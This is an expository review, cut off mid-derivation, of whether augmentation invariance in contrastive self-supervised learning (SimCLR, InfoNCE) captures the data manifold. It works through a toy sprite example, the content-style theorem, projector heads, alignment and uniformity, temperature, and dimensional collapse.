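# Does invariance to data augmentation make learned representations capture the data manifold?

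## What does it mean for a representation to capture the data manifold?

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. For images, many methods make two randomly altered copies of each picture, for example a crop and a recoloured version, and train the network to produce nearly the same output for both. Many of these methods, called contrastive methods, also push apart the outputs for copies of different pictures. The trained network turns any picture into a list of numbers, called the picture's representation, which engineers reuse for other tasks, such as sorting photographs into categories with only a few labelled examples.

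A common explanation for why training on altered copies of pictures works is that the network learns the shape of the data manifold, the thin, curved region that pictures of real things occupy in the space of all possible pictures. Whether it does depends on what "capturing" that shape means, and researchers have meant at least three different things by it.

### Pictures of one object

Suppose a program draws colour pictures of a single object on a black background, 64 pixels by 64. Each pixel has three brightness values, so a picture is a list of 12,288 numbers, or a point in a 12,288-dimensional space. The program draws each picture from five hidden quantities, called latent factors: shape (square, ellipse or heart), horizontal position, vertical position, size and hue. For a given shape, the other four determine the whole picture, so all the pictures of hearts form a four-dimensional surface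 inside the 12,288-dimensional space.

Researchers test their methods on datasets similar to this toy example. *Is Disentanglement all you need?* (2021) describes dSprites, which has 737,280 pictures of white shapes, one for every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 by 32 positions. *DAVA* (2023) lists a variant, AbstractDSprites, that also varies the colours of the object and the background.

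The manifold hypothesis is the conjecture that real data behave like the toy, although nobody wrote a program to generate them. *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012) formulates it as the claim that real-world data concentrate near a manifold of much lower dimension than the space around it. *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) gives two observations that make this plausible for photographs. Nearly all of pixel space consists of pictures that look like noise, and the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image, so the set must be curved. The same is true of the toy images. Averaging a heart on the left with a heart on the right gives two faint hearts, which the program never draws.

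"Manifold" is a loose word here, as *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) warns. Even the toy example has three separate surfaces, since no gradual change of position, size or hue turns a square into a heart. In 2023, Brown and colleagues found signs of the same thing in common image datasets, in work summarised by *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026). Images of one class seem to share a connected region, while different classes seem to lie on separate pieces that may differ in dimension. The dimension is also hard to measure. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) tests eight estimators on 698 pictures of a sculpted face, which most people in the field believe to vary in three ways (two for the camera, one for the light). Six of the eight estimates fall between 3.49 and 5.86, and the other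 two are 10.05 and 25.71. For photographs of the world, where no one knows the factors, "the" data manifold is therefore a working assumption.

When the heart moves slightly to the right, pixels along its right edge brighten, pixels along its left edge darken, and the rest stay the same. This pattern of changes is a tangent direction, meaning a direction in pixel space in which a small step stays on the manifold. Every picture in the toy example has four of them, one each for horizontal position, vertical position, size and hue, provided the heart's edges are slightly blurred so that pixels change smoothly. These directions differ between pictures because the heart's edges fall on different pixels. Adding random noise to every pixel is a step almost entirely off the manifold.

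### Sensitive or insensitive?

An encoder is the network that maps a picture to its representation. In 2012, Bengio, Courville and Vincent described the representation as a set of coordinates on the manifold. An ideal encoder's output should therefore change when the picture moves in a direction tangent to the manifold and stay the same when the picture moves off it. For example, sliding the heart should change the representation, but adding noise should not. They cite experiments by Rifai and colleagues with a contractive auto-encoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input while a penalty limits how sensitive its representation is to changes in that input. On images of digits, the few directions to which the trained network remained sensitive looked like small shifts and rotations.

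Small shifts do not turn a 4 into a 9, so Rifai and colleagues then trained a classifier to be insensitive to movement in the same directions that the representation had captured.

Augmentation-based methods move the throwing away into the training of the representation. An augmentation is a random alteration of an input, such as cropping or a change of colour, and an altered copy is a view. Two views of the same picture make a positive pair; views of two different pictures make a negative pair. Invariance means that the output does not change under the alteration, which Calder and Lee (2025), in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Through Variational Analysis and Neural Network Optimization Perspectives*, write as

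$$f(T(x)) = f(x)$$

for every picture $x$ and every augmentation $T$. One useless encoder satisfies this equation perfectly: the constant one, which gives every picture the same output. That failure is full collapse. In the milder version, dimensional collapse, the outputs vary but use only some of the available dimensions.

*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) describes augmentation in a way that connects the two vocabularies. As the strength of an augmentation varies continuously, say from no shift to a large one, the representation traces out a surface called the augmentation orbit. The directions in which the representation first moves away from that of the unaltered image span the augmentation tangent space. Training for invariance pushes each orbit to shrink to a point. If the augmentation is a shift, training therefore flattens one of the tangent directions of the data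 manifold, which is the kind of direction a representation should keep according to the 2012 view.

### Learning a map from pairs

The method goes back to Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, and they did set out to find a manifold. They wanted a function that takes images to a few coordinates, works on new images, and needs no meaningful distance between raw pixels, only a list of which training images count as similar. For a pair at distance $D$ in the output space, their loss is

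$$L = (1-Y)\,\tfrac{1}{2}D^2 + Y\,\tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\; m-D)^2,$$

where $Y$ is 0 for a similar pair and 1 for a dissimilar one. Similar pairs attract at any distance. Dissimilar pairs repel only while they are closer than the margin $m$. Drop the second term and a constant output brings the loss to zero, so the repulsion is there to prevent collapse.

They tried it on handwritten 4s and 9s, adding copies of each digit shifted left or right by three and six pixels. When each image counted as similar only to its five nearest neighbours in pixel distance, the two-dimensional map split into five clusters, one for each horizontal position, because a shifted 4 is far from the original in pixel distance. They then also counted each digit as similar to its own shifted copies and to those of its neighbours. The separate clusters disappeared, and similar characters in unseen test images landed close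 together whatever their shift.

The other experiment used 972 photographs of one airplane, taken from 18 compass angles and 9 heights under 6 lighting conditions. Two photographs counted as similar if their camera positions were adjacent, regardless of the light. The network had 20 hidden units and three outputs, and it arranged the 312 test images on a cylinder. An image's position around the cylinder depended on the compass angle, and its position along the cylinder depended on the height. Lighting had no effect on either.

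The airplane embedding recovers the manifold very cleanly, but largely because of how the pairs were chosen. The experimenters used known camera positions to pair each photograph with the next one around, so the pairs themselves formed a circle. In most later methods, a positive pair is two views of one picture, which gives no direct information about which *different* pictures are neighbours. The airplane result therefore supports the claim that training on pairs can lay out a manifold when the pairs trace it, but it leaves open what happens when random augmentations are the only source of pairs.

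### One step of training

The usual loss now is InfoNCE, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It replaces the margin with a guessing game: given one view, pick out its partner from a crowd. SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, uses this form of it:

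$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

$z_i$ is the network's output for one view, the anchor, and $z_j$ is its output for the other view of the same picture, the positive. Cosine similarity, $\mathrm{sim}$, is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite ways. A batch of $N$ pictures gives $2N$ views, and the sum in the denominator runs over all of them except the anchor, which leaves the positive and $2(N-1)$ negatives. A smaller temperature $\tau > 0$ makes the loss depend more on the negatives that most resemble the anchor. The fraction is the probability that a classifier with these scores would give to the positive.

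For example, with two pictures and $\tau = 0.5$, suppose the anchor has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 and −0.2 to the two negatives. The fraction is about 0.76 and the loss is 0.27. If the network collapses and every similarity becomes 1, the fraction falls to one third and the loss rises to 1.10, even though the positive pair now matches perfectly.

For the coloured object, a step in the style of SimCLR goes like this.

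1. Draw a batch of pictures, for instance a red heart at the upper left and a blue square in the middle. (The default batch in SimCLR is 4,096.)
2. Alter each picture twice at random. SimCLR crops and resizes, distorts the colours and blurs, which in the toy mostly means changing position, size and hue. The heart yields a small orange heart near the centre and a large green one at the right.
3. Pass all four views through the encoder $f$ to get representations $h$. With the standard network these have 2,048 numbers each.
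4. Pass each $h$ through the projector $g$, a small network with one hidden layer, to get the vectors $z$, of 128 numbers.
5. Compute all the similarities, let each view take a turn as anchor, and average the losses.
6. Adjust the weights of $f$ and $g$ a little in the direction that lowers the average, and start again with new pictures.

After training, engineers discard the projector and keep the encoder. To find out what the encoder has learned, they usually freeze it and train a linear probe, a classifier or regressor that can only take weighted sums of the numbers in $h$. If a linear probe can accurately predict hue from $h$, then $h$ encodes hue in a linearly accessible form.

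The loss acts on $z$, the output of a projector that is discarded after training, and not on $h$, the representation people use. Chen and colleagues (2020) found that $h$ beat $z$ by more than ten percentage points in linear probing. They also added random rotations to the training augmentations, then trained small networks to guess which of four rotations a picture had undergone. The networks were right 67.6% of the time from $h$ and 25.6% from $z$, where chance is 25%. *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (Cosentino, Sengupta and colleagues, 2022) reported, using a small network on CIFAR-100 images, that stronger augmentations push the projector towards invariance more than they push the encoder. Chaudhry has since given a geometric explanation, with the example that colour augmentations acting directly on the encoder would hurt someone who wants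 to tell cat breeds apart by coat colour, and that the projector absorbs most of this damage. So $z$ is close to invariant, but $h$ is only partly invariant.

The interpretation of the InfoNCE loss has also changed. Van den Oord and colleagues showed that lowering it raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two halves of a positive pair, which measures how much one half reveals about the other. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* that InfoNCE is not a valid estimate of mutual information, and they found that correcting it did not make the representations better at later tasks. On their account, the network learns a density ratio, which is how much more often two views occur together than they would by chance. The augmentations determine which views occur together, so this ratio depends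 on how the pairs are made.

### Three senses of capture

An encoder captures the manifold in the *direction* sense if its output stays constant along the directions in which augmentations move a picture. It captures the manifold in the *neighbourhood* sense if pictures that are close on the manifold get close representations and separate clusters stay separate. It captures the manifold in the *coordinate* sense if the representation recovers the latent factors, usually up to a linear map, so that a linear probe can read off each one.

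People switch between these different meanings without noticing. We can compare five encoders for the coloured object, with a random shift as the only augmentation.

| What the encoder outputs | Direction | Neighbourhood | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed vector for every picture | yes | no | no |
| An arbitrary code for each combination of shape, size and hue | yes | no | no |
| Shape, size and hue, as smoothly varying numbers | yes | yes | all but position |
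| Shape, position, size and hue | no | yes | yes |
| The same factors, smoothly but nonlinearly warped | no | yes | no |

The arbitrary code is the troubling row because it is perfectly invariant to shifts and distinguishes pictures, yet it can place a red heart and a very slightly more orange heart on opposite sides of the space. This matters for SimCLR. Calder and Lee prove that once an encoder is exactly invariant, the SimCLR loss depends only on how the outputs spread out, not on which pictures go where.

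The coordinate sense has a weaker and a stricter version. Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, imagines one encoder that outputs a sprite's horizontal and vertical position and another that outputs the sum and difference of the two. Both encoders hold the same information and recover the position up to a linear map, and a probe that reads the whole vector does equally well on either. Only the first gives each factor its own coordinate, which is the stricter standard that Smith pursues.

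The direction sense and the coordinate sense contradict each other, because an encoder that is exactly invariant to shifts cannot represent where the heart is. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) distinguish the Invariance Explanation, on which contrastive learning removes nuisance factors, from the Recovery Explanation, on which it finds the factors that generated the data. They favour recovery, which requires positive pairs to vary in *every* factor, including shape. This is almost the reverse of what the Invariance Explanation calls for. In their theory, the two views end up close together but not identical, and how close they are carries the information about distance. When the simulated positive pairs always shared one fixed factor, a general-purpose network mostly failed to recover the coordinates.

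### The argument under test

The geometric explanation usually runs in three steps.

1. An augmentation moves a picture along its data manifold.
2. Training on positive pairs makes the representation invariant, and so removes the directions of that movement.
3. What remains is the structure that matters.

Each step can fail in the toy example. A greyscale augmentation yields a grey heart, which the drawing program never produces, so step 1 is false for a standard augmentation. Real augmentations are often this strong, and the defence of using them is that they at least make views of different pictures overlap. Testing this defence requires asking how overlapping augmentations link different samples.

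Step 2 depends on which features invariance keeps. According to the content and style theorem, representations keep, as a block, the factors that augmentations don't change. But training sometimes also drops features that no augmentation changed, and why it does so is a separate question for Step 2.

The argument depends mostly on step 3, because "what remains" could be a tidy arrangement of shapes or the arbitrary code from the table, and invariance alone doesn't determine which. So we need to ask what negative pairs add, whether an encoder can minimise the loss and still ignore the structure of the data, and under what conditions training recovers the hidden factors. Researchers often describe the role of negative pairs as a balance between alignment (positive pairs close) and uniformity (all outputs evenly spread). "Matters" is a claim about use as well as geometry, so it depends on which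 tasks and data these representations generalise to, whether invariance is really what makes the methods work on large datasets, and whether a representation can keep information that invariance would discard, such as the position of the heart, for someone who turns out to need it.

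## Which features does invariance to augmentations keep, and which does it remove?

Training never makes an encoder perfectly invariant, but perfect invariance is the place to start because the set of augmentations alone then determines the upper limit on what a representation can contain.

### Orbits

Take a collection of transformations in which any two combine into another and each has an inverse. Mathematicians call this a group. The orbit of a sample $x$ is the set of everything that the group $G$ can turn it into:

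$$G \cdot x = \{\, g x : g \in G \,\}.$$

Any two orbits are either identical or disjoint, so the orbits partition the input space. A function $T$ is a maximal invariant if it is constant on each orbit and takes different values on different orbits. The simplest example, from *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (2019), maps each sample to its orbit.

A function $\phi$ is invariant exactly when $\phi = k \circ T$ for some function $k$, a result that *On the Limits of Topological Data Analysis for Statistical Inference* (2020) takes from Eaton (1989). If $\phi$ is invariant, it has a single value on each orbit, and $T(x)$ identifies the orbit, so we can define $k(T(x))$ as that value. Conversely, $T(x)$ is the same for every point in an orbit, so any function of $T(x)$ is invariant.

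Suppose the augmentations of the coloured object are hue changes and shifts, and that an object leaving the frame on one side re-enters on the other, so that every shift has an inverse. The orbit of a small red heart at the upper left then contains hearts of the same size in every hue and at every position. Sliding the object to the centre and painting it red gives a maximal invariant, because pictures that yield the same centred red object can differ only in position and hue. *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks* (2019) describes this general method of choosing one representative per orbit. Every exactly invariant encoder therefore has the form $k(\text{shape}, \text{size})$, and with hue changes alone it would be $k(\text{shape}, \text{size}, \text{position})$. These are the most features the encoder can keep, since $k$ may also scramble or discard shape and size.

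Exact invariance to weak augmentations can still remove a feature. At its default strength, SimCLR's colour distortion shifts the hue by at most a fifth of the colour wheel. But an encoder that is invariant to every shift up to that size is also invariant to three in a row, which is enough to reach the opposite colour.

Crops have no inverse, because the pixels they cut away can't be restored. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (2021) therefore replaces the group with an equivalence relation, a rule that sorts inputs into classes, and the same argument about maximal invariants still holds. But exact invariance has harsher consequences for crops, because if two pictures can produce the same crop, the encoder must give both the output of that crop. SimCLR crops cover between 8% and 100% of the image area, so a crop of the picture with the coloured object can easily miss the object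 and come out black. If every picture has some such crop, only a constant encoder is exactly invariant, so training can aim only for approximate invariance.

### Content and style

Orbits limit what an encoder can keep. To show that training does keep everything within that limit takes a model of how the data arise, and the best-known one comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They split the latent factors into content $c$ and style $s$. A function $f$ draws the observation, $x = f(c, s)$, and an augmentation produces $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$. All factors are continuous. The theorem then needs five assumptions:

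1. Augmentations leave the content exactly as it was.
2. Each augmentation redraws a random subset of the style variables and leaves the others alone.
3. The function $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse. No two settings of the factors look alike, and every augmented picture is one that $f$ could have drawn.
4. The factors have a smooth probability density that is positive almost everywhere, so there are no gaps in the combinations that occur.
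5. Every style variable has some chance of changing, and when it changes it can reach any value in a neighbourhood of its old one.

The encoder $g$ is any smooth function whose output has as many dimensions as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(g(x)),$$

where the entropy $H$ is largest when the outputs fill the available space evenly. InfoNCE approaches an objective of this kind as the number of negatives grows. The conclusion is that $g(x) = h(c)$ for an invertible function $h$. The output contains all of the content and nothing else, and von Kügelgen and colleagues say that training identifies the content as a block.

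The proof first shows that the minimum is zero. A map that spreads $c$ uniformly over the unit cube makes the distance term zero and the entropy as large as it can be, which is also zero. Every minimiser must therefore be exactly invariant and uniformly distributed. If its output depended on style in some region, then by assumptions 4 and 5 training would sometimes produce a positive pair from that region with different outputs, which contradicts exact invariance. The output therefore depends only on content. Finally, a smooth map that carries the content's density onto a uniform one cannot fold or flatten the content space, so it is invertible.

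If the toy example contains only hearts, size is the only content variable. A smooth, invertible, evenly spread output must be either the fraction of hearts smaller than the one pictured or one minus that fraction. Nearby sizes therefore get nearby outputs, which rules out the arbitrary code. With two or more content variables, infinitely many warped maps reach the minimum, and the theorem does not determine which one is learned.

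### When style depends on content

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with five content and five style variables, mixed through a three-layer network. They trained an encoder with InfoNCE and measured how well a regression could predict the content variables and the style variables from its output, using $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for none. When all the variables were independent, the score was 1.00 for content and 0.07 for style. The style score rose to 0.37 when the variables within each group were correlated, and to 0.80 when style also depended on content, while the content score never fell below 0.98.

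The score of 0.80 comes mostly from the simulation's design, not from a failure of invariance. Style was partly a linear function of content, so content predicts much of the style, and invariance removes only the part that content does not predict. If most hearts in the toy were red, a probe could still guess the hue from the shape, even with an encoder that was perfectly invariant to hue. The 0.37 arose because correlated content variables need fewer than five dimensions, and the network used the spare ones for style because that raises the entropy.

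The second experiment used rendered images of seven kinds of object, from teapots to hares, under a coloured spotlight. The researchers built in dependences, so that hares, for example, tend to match their background. They trained a standard image network in the SimCLR style with an output of eight numbers. These are some of the scores, with accuracy for the object's class (chance is 0.14) and $R^2$ for the rest:

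| What differed between the two views | Class | Object position | Object rotation | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Hues, changed in the renderer | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

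Invariance mostly removes the features the theorem predicts. Colour distortion removed the hues, and large crops alone removed position. When the renderer changed the object's hue directly, the hue still scored 0.30, which is roughly what can be predicted from class and surroundings.

The row for crops with colour distortion, the main pair of augmentations in SimCLR, fits less well. Von Kügelgen and colleagues interpret it as isolating class as the only content. Yet rotation scored 0.74 in this row and only 0.28 when the renderer changed rotation directly, so class explains well under half of the 0.74. Position scored 0.59, although crops alone had removed it. What an augmentation removes evidently depends on which others are used with it. The network also lost information it would be expected to keep, since no augmentation changed the class, but under crops alone the network mostly lost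 it.

### Who decides what counts as style

This theory defines content as whatever the augmentations leave unchanged. People choose the augmentations by hand, so they also choose what the encoder may discard, often without listing it. The standard recipe alters the position, size and hue of the coloured object, so shape is the only content left. That is enough for classifying objects by shape but not for measuring their size or position. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care in medical imaging for this reason. Zaliaduonis and colleagues use the same point to object to the Invariance Explanation as a whole, because it doesn't identify the nuisance factors, and a later task may need a factor that was treated as a nuisance in training.

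Real augmentations also break the assumptions. Colour distortion varies the colours of a rendered scene along roughly three dimensions, but the renderer varied only the hue, so $f$ could not have generated the distorted image. Rotating a whole image changes the object's position as well as its orientation, and such linked changes may violate assumption 5. Crops can violate assumption 1. In a photograph of a dog beside a car, one crop may contain only the dog and the other only the car. Training then pulls the representations of the dog and the car together, although the two crops may share little more than the lighting and the street.

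### Before and after the projector

The most direct evidence of removal in a trained network is still the 2020 probe by Chen and colleagues, which compared the encoder's output $h$ with the projector's output $z$. Besides rotation, they tested three other transformations. They gave both vectors 2,048 numbers, so a difference in size cannot explain the gap. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| What the probe had to guess | Chance | From $h$ | From $z$ |
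|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
| Which of four rotations | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Original or with added noise | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

$z$ keeps no information about rotation and almost none about noise or edge filtering. The colour row is the exception. Although greyscaling was one of the training augmentations, whether an image was greyscaled can still be predicted from $z$ almost every time. That probe tests only whether a picture has colour, so the result is little evidence of whether a particular hue survives.

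*Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2020) reports a similar contrast. Images reconstructed from $h$ kept most of the colour, shape, location and orientation of the originals, while those from $z$ kept only the most discriminative information. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also found this contrast in their rendered scenes. When only positions changed between views, the object's horizontal position scored 0.01 at the output and 0.78 one layer earlier.

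The encoder can keep this information because the loss depends on it only through $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is now the encoder and $g$ the projector. As an augmentation gets stronger, $h$ starts to move in some direction $v$. Chaudhry writes the condition for invariance as

$$J_g(h)\, v = 0,$$

where $J_g$ is the matrix of the projector's derivatives. The encoder can satisfy this by not moving at all ($v = 0$). It can also move freely, as long as the projector flattens that direction, and the loss is the same either way.

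The loss allows the encoder to keep more, but this doesn't explain why it does. Chaudhry argues that if the projector is linear, nothing in the loss sustains the parts of $h$ that the projector ignores, so the usual penalty on large weights gradually shrinks them away. A nonlinear projector can ignore different directions at different points, so every direction is useful somewhere. In experiments on small images, linear-probe accuracy on $h$ rose from 68.1% with a linear projector to 75.2% with a three-layer nonlinear one, while accuracy on $z$ fell from 64.2% to 51.1%.

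Others describe the projector as a filter. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) uses this view to derive guarantees for how well $h$ serves later tasks. *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) argues that filtering cannot be the whole explanation, because forcing the encoder's own output to collapse, to imitate the filter without a projector, did not bring the same benefit. On this account, the projector helps mainly by letting the encoder's outputs vary in more independent directions, which makes classes easier to separate.

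Keeping more information isn't always an advantage. In a test on coloured handwritten digits, *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) found that adding a projector left more information about the colour-based domain in $h$ and lowered accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar domains. The effect may not carry over to natural images. Invariance can also be added later, if it is needed. In *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025) placed a small network, trained for rotation invariance, between a linear classifier and frozen features from DINO, a self-supervised image model. The classifier's accuracy on arbitrarily rotated pictures rose from 71% to 94%. But no added layer can restore a factor that the features have lost.

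### Shrinking orbits or merging them

The discussion so far has assumed that invariance merges each orbit into a single point. Li (2026) argues in *Visual Language Hypothesis* that contrastive training does not do this. Training changes the network continuously, so it can stretch and squeeze the set of outputs, but each orbit remains a "thick" set. For example, the hues of the heart form a closed loop, which is still a loop when squeezed to a thousandth of its size.

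The formal version of this argument assumes that the encoder gives different inputs different outputs throughout training, which is already most of the conclusion. Real networks need not satisfy this assumption. Many of their units output zero for every negative input, so a network can give different inputs the same output.

As a description of trained networks, though, Li's claim fits the measurements. Chaudhry rotated small photographs through a full circle and measured how far each one's outputs spread around their average. The spread was about 22 times smaller after the projector than before it, but not zero. Much of that was general shrinkage, since distances within orbits fell by a factor of 4.8 and distances between class centres fell by a factor of 3.9. In a vision transformer, the spread fell about 4,000-fold, but a linear probe's accuracy at predicting the rotation angle dropped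 only from 40.8% to 34.9%. A probe can magnify small differences, so shrinking an orbit hides much less than merging it into a single point would.

How far orbits shrink also depends on the loss. Chaudhry found that, among published models, the projector of one DINO model cut the variance of the outputs about 2,500-fold when a picture's hue changed. The factor was 2.5 for Barlow Twins, which penalises correlated output dimensions instead of using negative pairs. VICReg, which has a similar penalty, showed hardly any reduction. In both Barlow Twins and VICReg, altered copies of a picture were less alike after the projector than before it. Chaudhry's explanation is that a penalty like VICReg's requires outputs to vary in every dimension, and that the projector meets this requirement so that the encoder can keep similar pictures clustered.

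## What do negative pairs add to invariance?

We learn little from how much an encoder shrinks each orbit unless we also know how far apart it places different orbits. A constant encoder, for example, shrinks every orbit to the same point. SimCLR and related methods keep orbits apart by repelling negative pairs. This repulsion also affects which directions of the data manifold the trained encoder preserves.

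### Collapse without repulsion

Without its denominator, InfoNCE would depend only on the similarity of positive pairs, so a constant encoder would minimise it as well as any other exactly invariant encoder.

Trained networks can collapse in this way. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, trained small networks on STL-10, a set of colour photographs, with one penalty for distance between positive pairs and another for crowding among all outputs. When the first penalty had a much larger weight than the second, the network mapped every input to the same vector. When the ratio of the first weight to the second was below about four, the representation stayed good and its quality depended little on the exact ratio.

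### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola also showed that InfoNCE contains both penalties. Write $z(x)$ for the projector's output for a view $x$, scaled to length 1 so that it lies on a sphere. For a positive $x^+$ and $M$ negatives $x^-_k$, taking the logarithm in InfoNCE apart gives an average loss of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[z(x)\cdot z(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(e^{z(x)\cdot z(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{z(x)\cdot z(x^-_k)/\tau}\right)\right].$$

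Now pull a factor of $M$ out of the remaining logarithm. It contributes $\log M$, which does not depend on the encoder. What stays inside is the positive's term divided by $M$, which vanishes as $M$ grows, and the average over the negatives, which approaches its expected value. So

$$\lim_{M\to\infty}\left(\mathcal{L} - \log M\right) = -\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\left[z(x)\cdot z(x^+)\right] + \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{z(x)\cdot z(x^-)/\tau}\right].$$

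The first term is lowest exactly when the two members of every positive pair have the same representation (perfect alignment). The second is lowest when the representations cover the sphere evenly (perfect uniformity), if some encoder can achieve this. The error from using a finite number $M$ of negatives shrinks like $1/\sqrt{M}$, so halving it takes four times as many negatives.

Suppose $z$ has 128 numbers, as in SimCLR, and $\tau = 0.5$. If every input gets the same output, the first term is −2 and the second is +2, for a total of 0. If positive pairs coincide and the outputs are evenly spread, the first term is still −2, but the second is only about 0.016, because two random directions in 128 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. On a circle, where $z$ has two numbers, the second term can't go below 0.82.

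Real data can't reach the ideal total of −1.98. With a finite dataset, perfect alignment gives one point per picture, and finitely many points can't cover a sphere evenly. A low-dimensional manifold can't either. The pictures of hearts form a four-dimensional surface, and no smooth encoder can stretch it over the 127-dimensional surface of the sphere. The repulsion therefore spreads the manifold out as far as possible, which keeps pictures distinguishable but doesn't necessarily preserve the distances between them. It also doesn't determine which picture maps to which point, as Calder and Lee proved for exactly invariant encoders.

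To measure uniformity, Wang and Isola used

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[e^{-t\lVert z(x)-z(y)\rVert^2}\right], \qquad t > 0,$$

with $x$ and $y$ drawn independently. The more obvious choice, the average similarity between outputs, fails because it is lowest for any set of outputs whose mean is zero. An encoder that sends half the pictures to the north pole and half to the south pole would pass that test perfectly.

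Wang and Isola (2020) trained 306 encoders on STL-10 with different losses and settings, and the most accurate ones scored well on both alignment and uniformity. They then continued training an encoder that they had first trained at a poor temperature. Improving only one property lowered its accuracy, while improving both raised it. This is better evidence than the correlation across encoders, because they changed the properties directly.

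Training with the two penalties alone reached 81.2% on STL-10, against 80.5% for the best InfoNCE encoder, and the two approaches nearly tied on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. On text, the penalties did clearly worse, reaching 73.8% against InfoNCE's 77.5% at telling positive film reviews from negative ones. So with finitely many negatives, the two penalties describe InfoNCE well but can't always replace it.

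### Temperature

InfoNCE doesn't push all negatives equally. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, calculated how the loss changes with the similarity $s_k$ between the anchor and one negative. If $s_+$ is the similarity to the positive,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_k} = \frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_m e^{s_m/\tau}}.$$

The denominator is the same for every negative, so the push on each is proportional to $e^{s_k/\tau}$. The pull on the positive equals the sum of these pushes.

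Suppose the anchor is a red heart whose positive has similarity 1 to it. One negative, a slightly more orange heart, has similarity 0.8, and another, a blue square, has −0.5. The loss pushes the orange heart away $e^{1.3/\tau}$ times as strongly as the blue square.

| | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Push on the orange heart | 0.78 | 1.19 |
| Push on the blue square | 0.058 | 0.0000027 |
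| Ratio of the pushes | about 13 | about 440,000 |
| Pull on the positive | 0.84 | 1.19 |

At the lower temperature, nearly all the repulsion falls on the orange heart, a neighbour of the red one on the data manifold, and almost none on the blue square. Pushing neighbours apart improves uniformity, because the outputs crowd together where neighbours are, but it works against capturing the manifold in the neighbourhood sense.

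Wang and Liu call this the uniformity-tolerance dilemma, and they measured both sides of it. "Tolerance" is the average similarity between pictures of the same class. These are their results on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, with uniformity as minus the measure above, so that higher means more even:

| Temperature | Accuracy (%) | Uniformity | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 71.5 | 3.92 | 0.09 |
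| 0.3 | 75.1 | 3.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 69.0 | 3.32 | 0.43 |
| 1.0 | 63.6 | 3.08 | 0.46 |
| Infinite (all negatives pushed equally) | 48.1 | 1.74 | 0.53 |

Accuracy peaked at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.3 on all four of Wang and Liu's datasets. The last row suggests that a loss must concentrate on nearby negatives to work well, and a further experiment supports this. When they pushed equally on only the 4,095 nearest negatives, accuracy rose from 48.1% to 74.3%. But as the temperature approaches zero, only the nearest negative matters, and a network they trained with this limiting loss learned nothing useful.

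A later analysis, *Understanding InfoNCE* (2025), argues that temperature changes how sensitive the loss is to small differences in similarity, but not what training converges to. The two accounts are compatible if training converges to the same set of probabilities at every temperature. For one picture to be ten times as probable a match as another, their similarities must differ by $2.3\tau$, which is 1.15 at a temperature of 0.5 but only 0.23 at 0.1. The same probabilities can therefore correspond to very different arrangements of the outputs.

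### Dimensional collapse

Repulsion doesn't make the outputs use every available dimension. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs (passes through the dataset) and found that its 128-number outputs had practically zero variation along some directions.

To find out why, they studied the simplest possible network, a single matrix $W$ with output $z = Wx$. Augmentations add random noise to the input, and the loss is a version of InfoNCE that compares outputs by distance. They showed that gradient descent with very small steps changes the matrix according to

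$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1,$$

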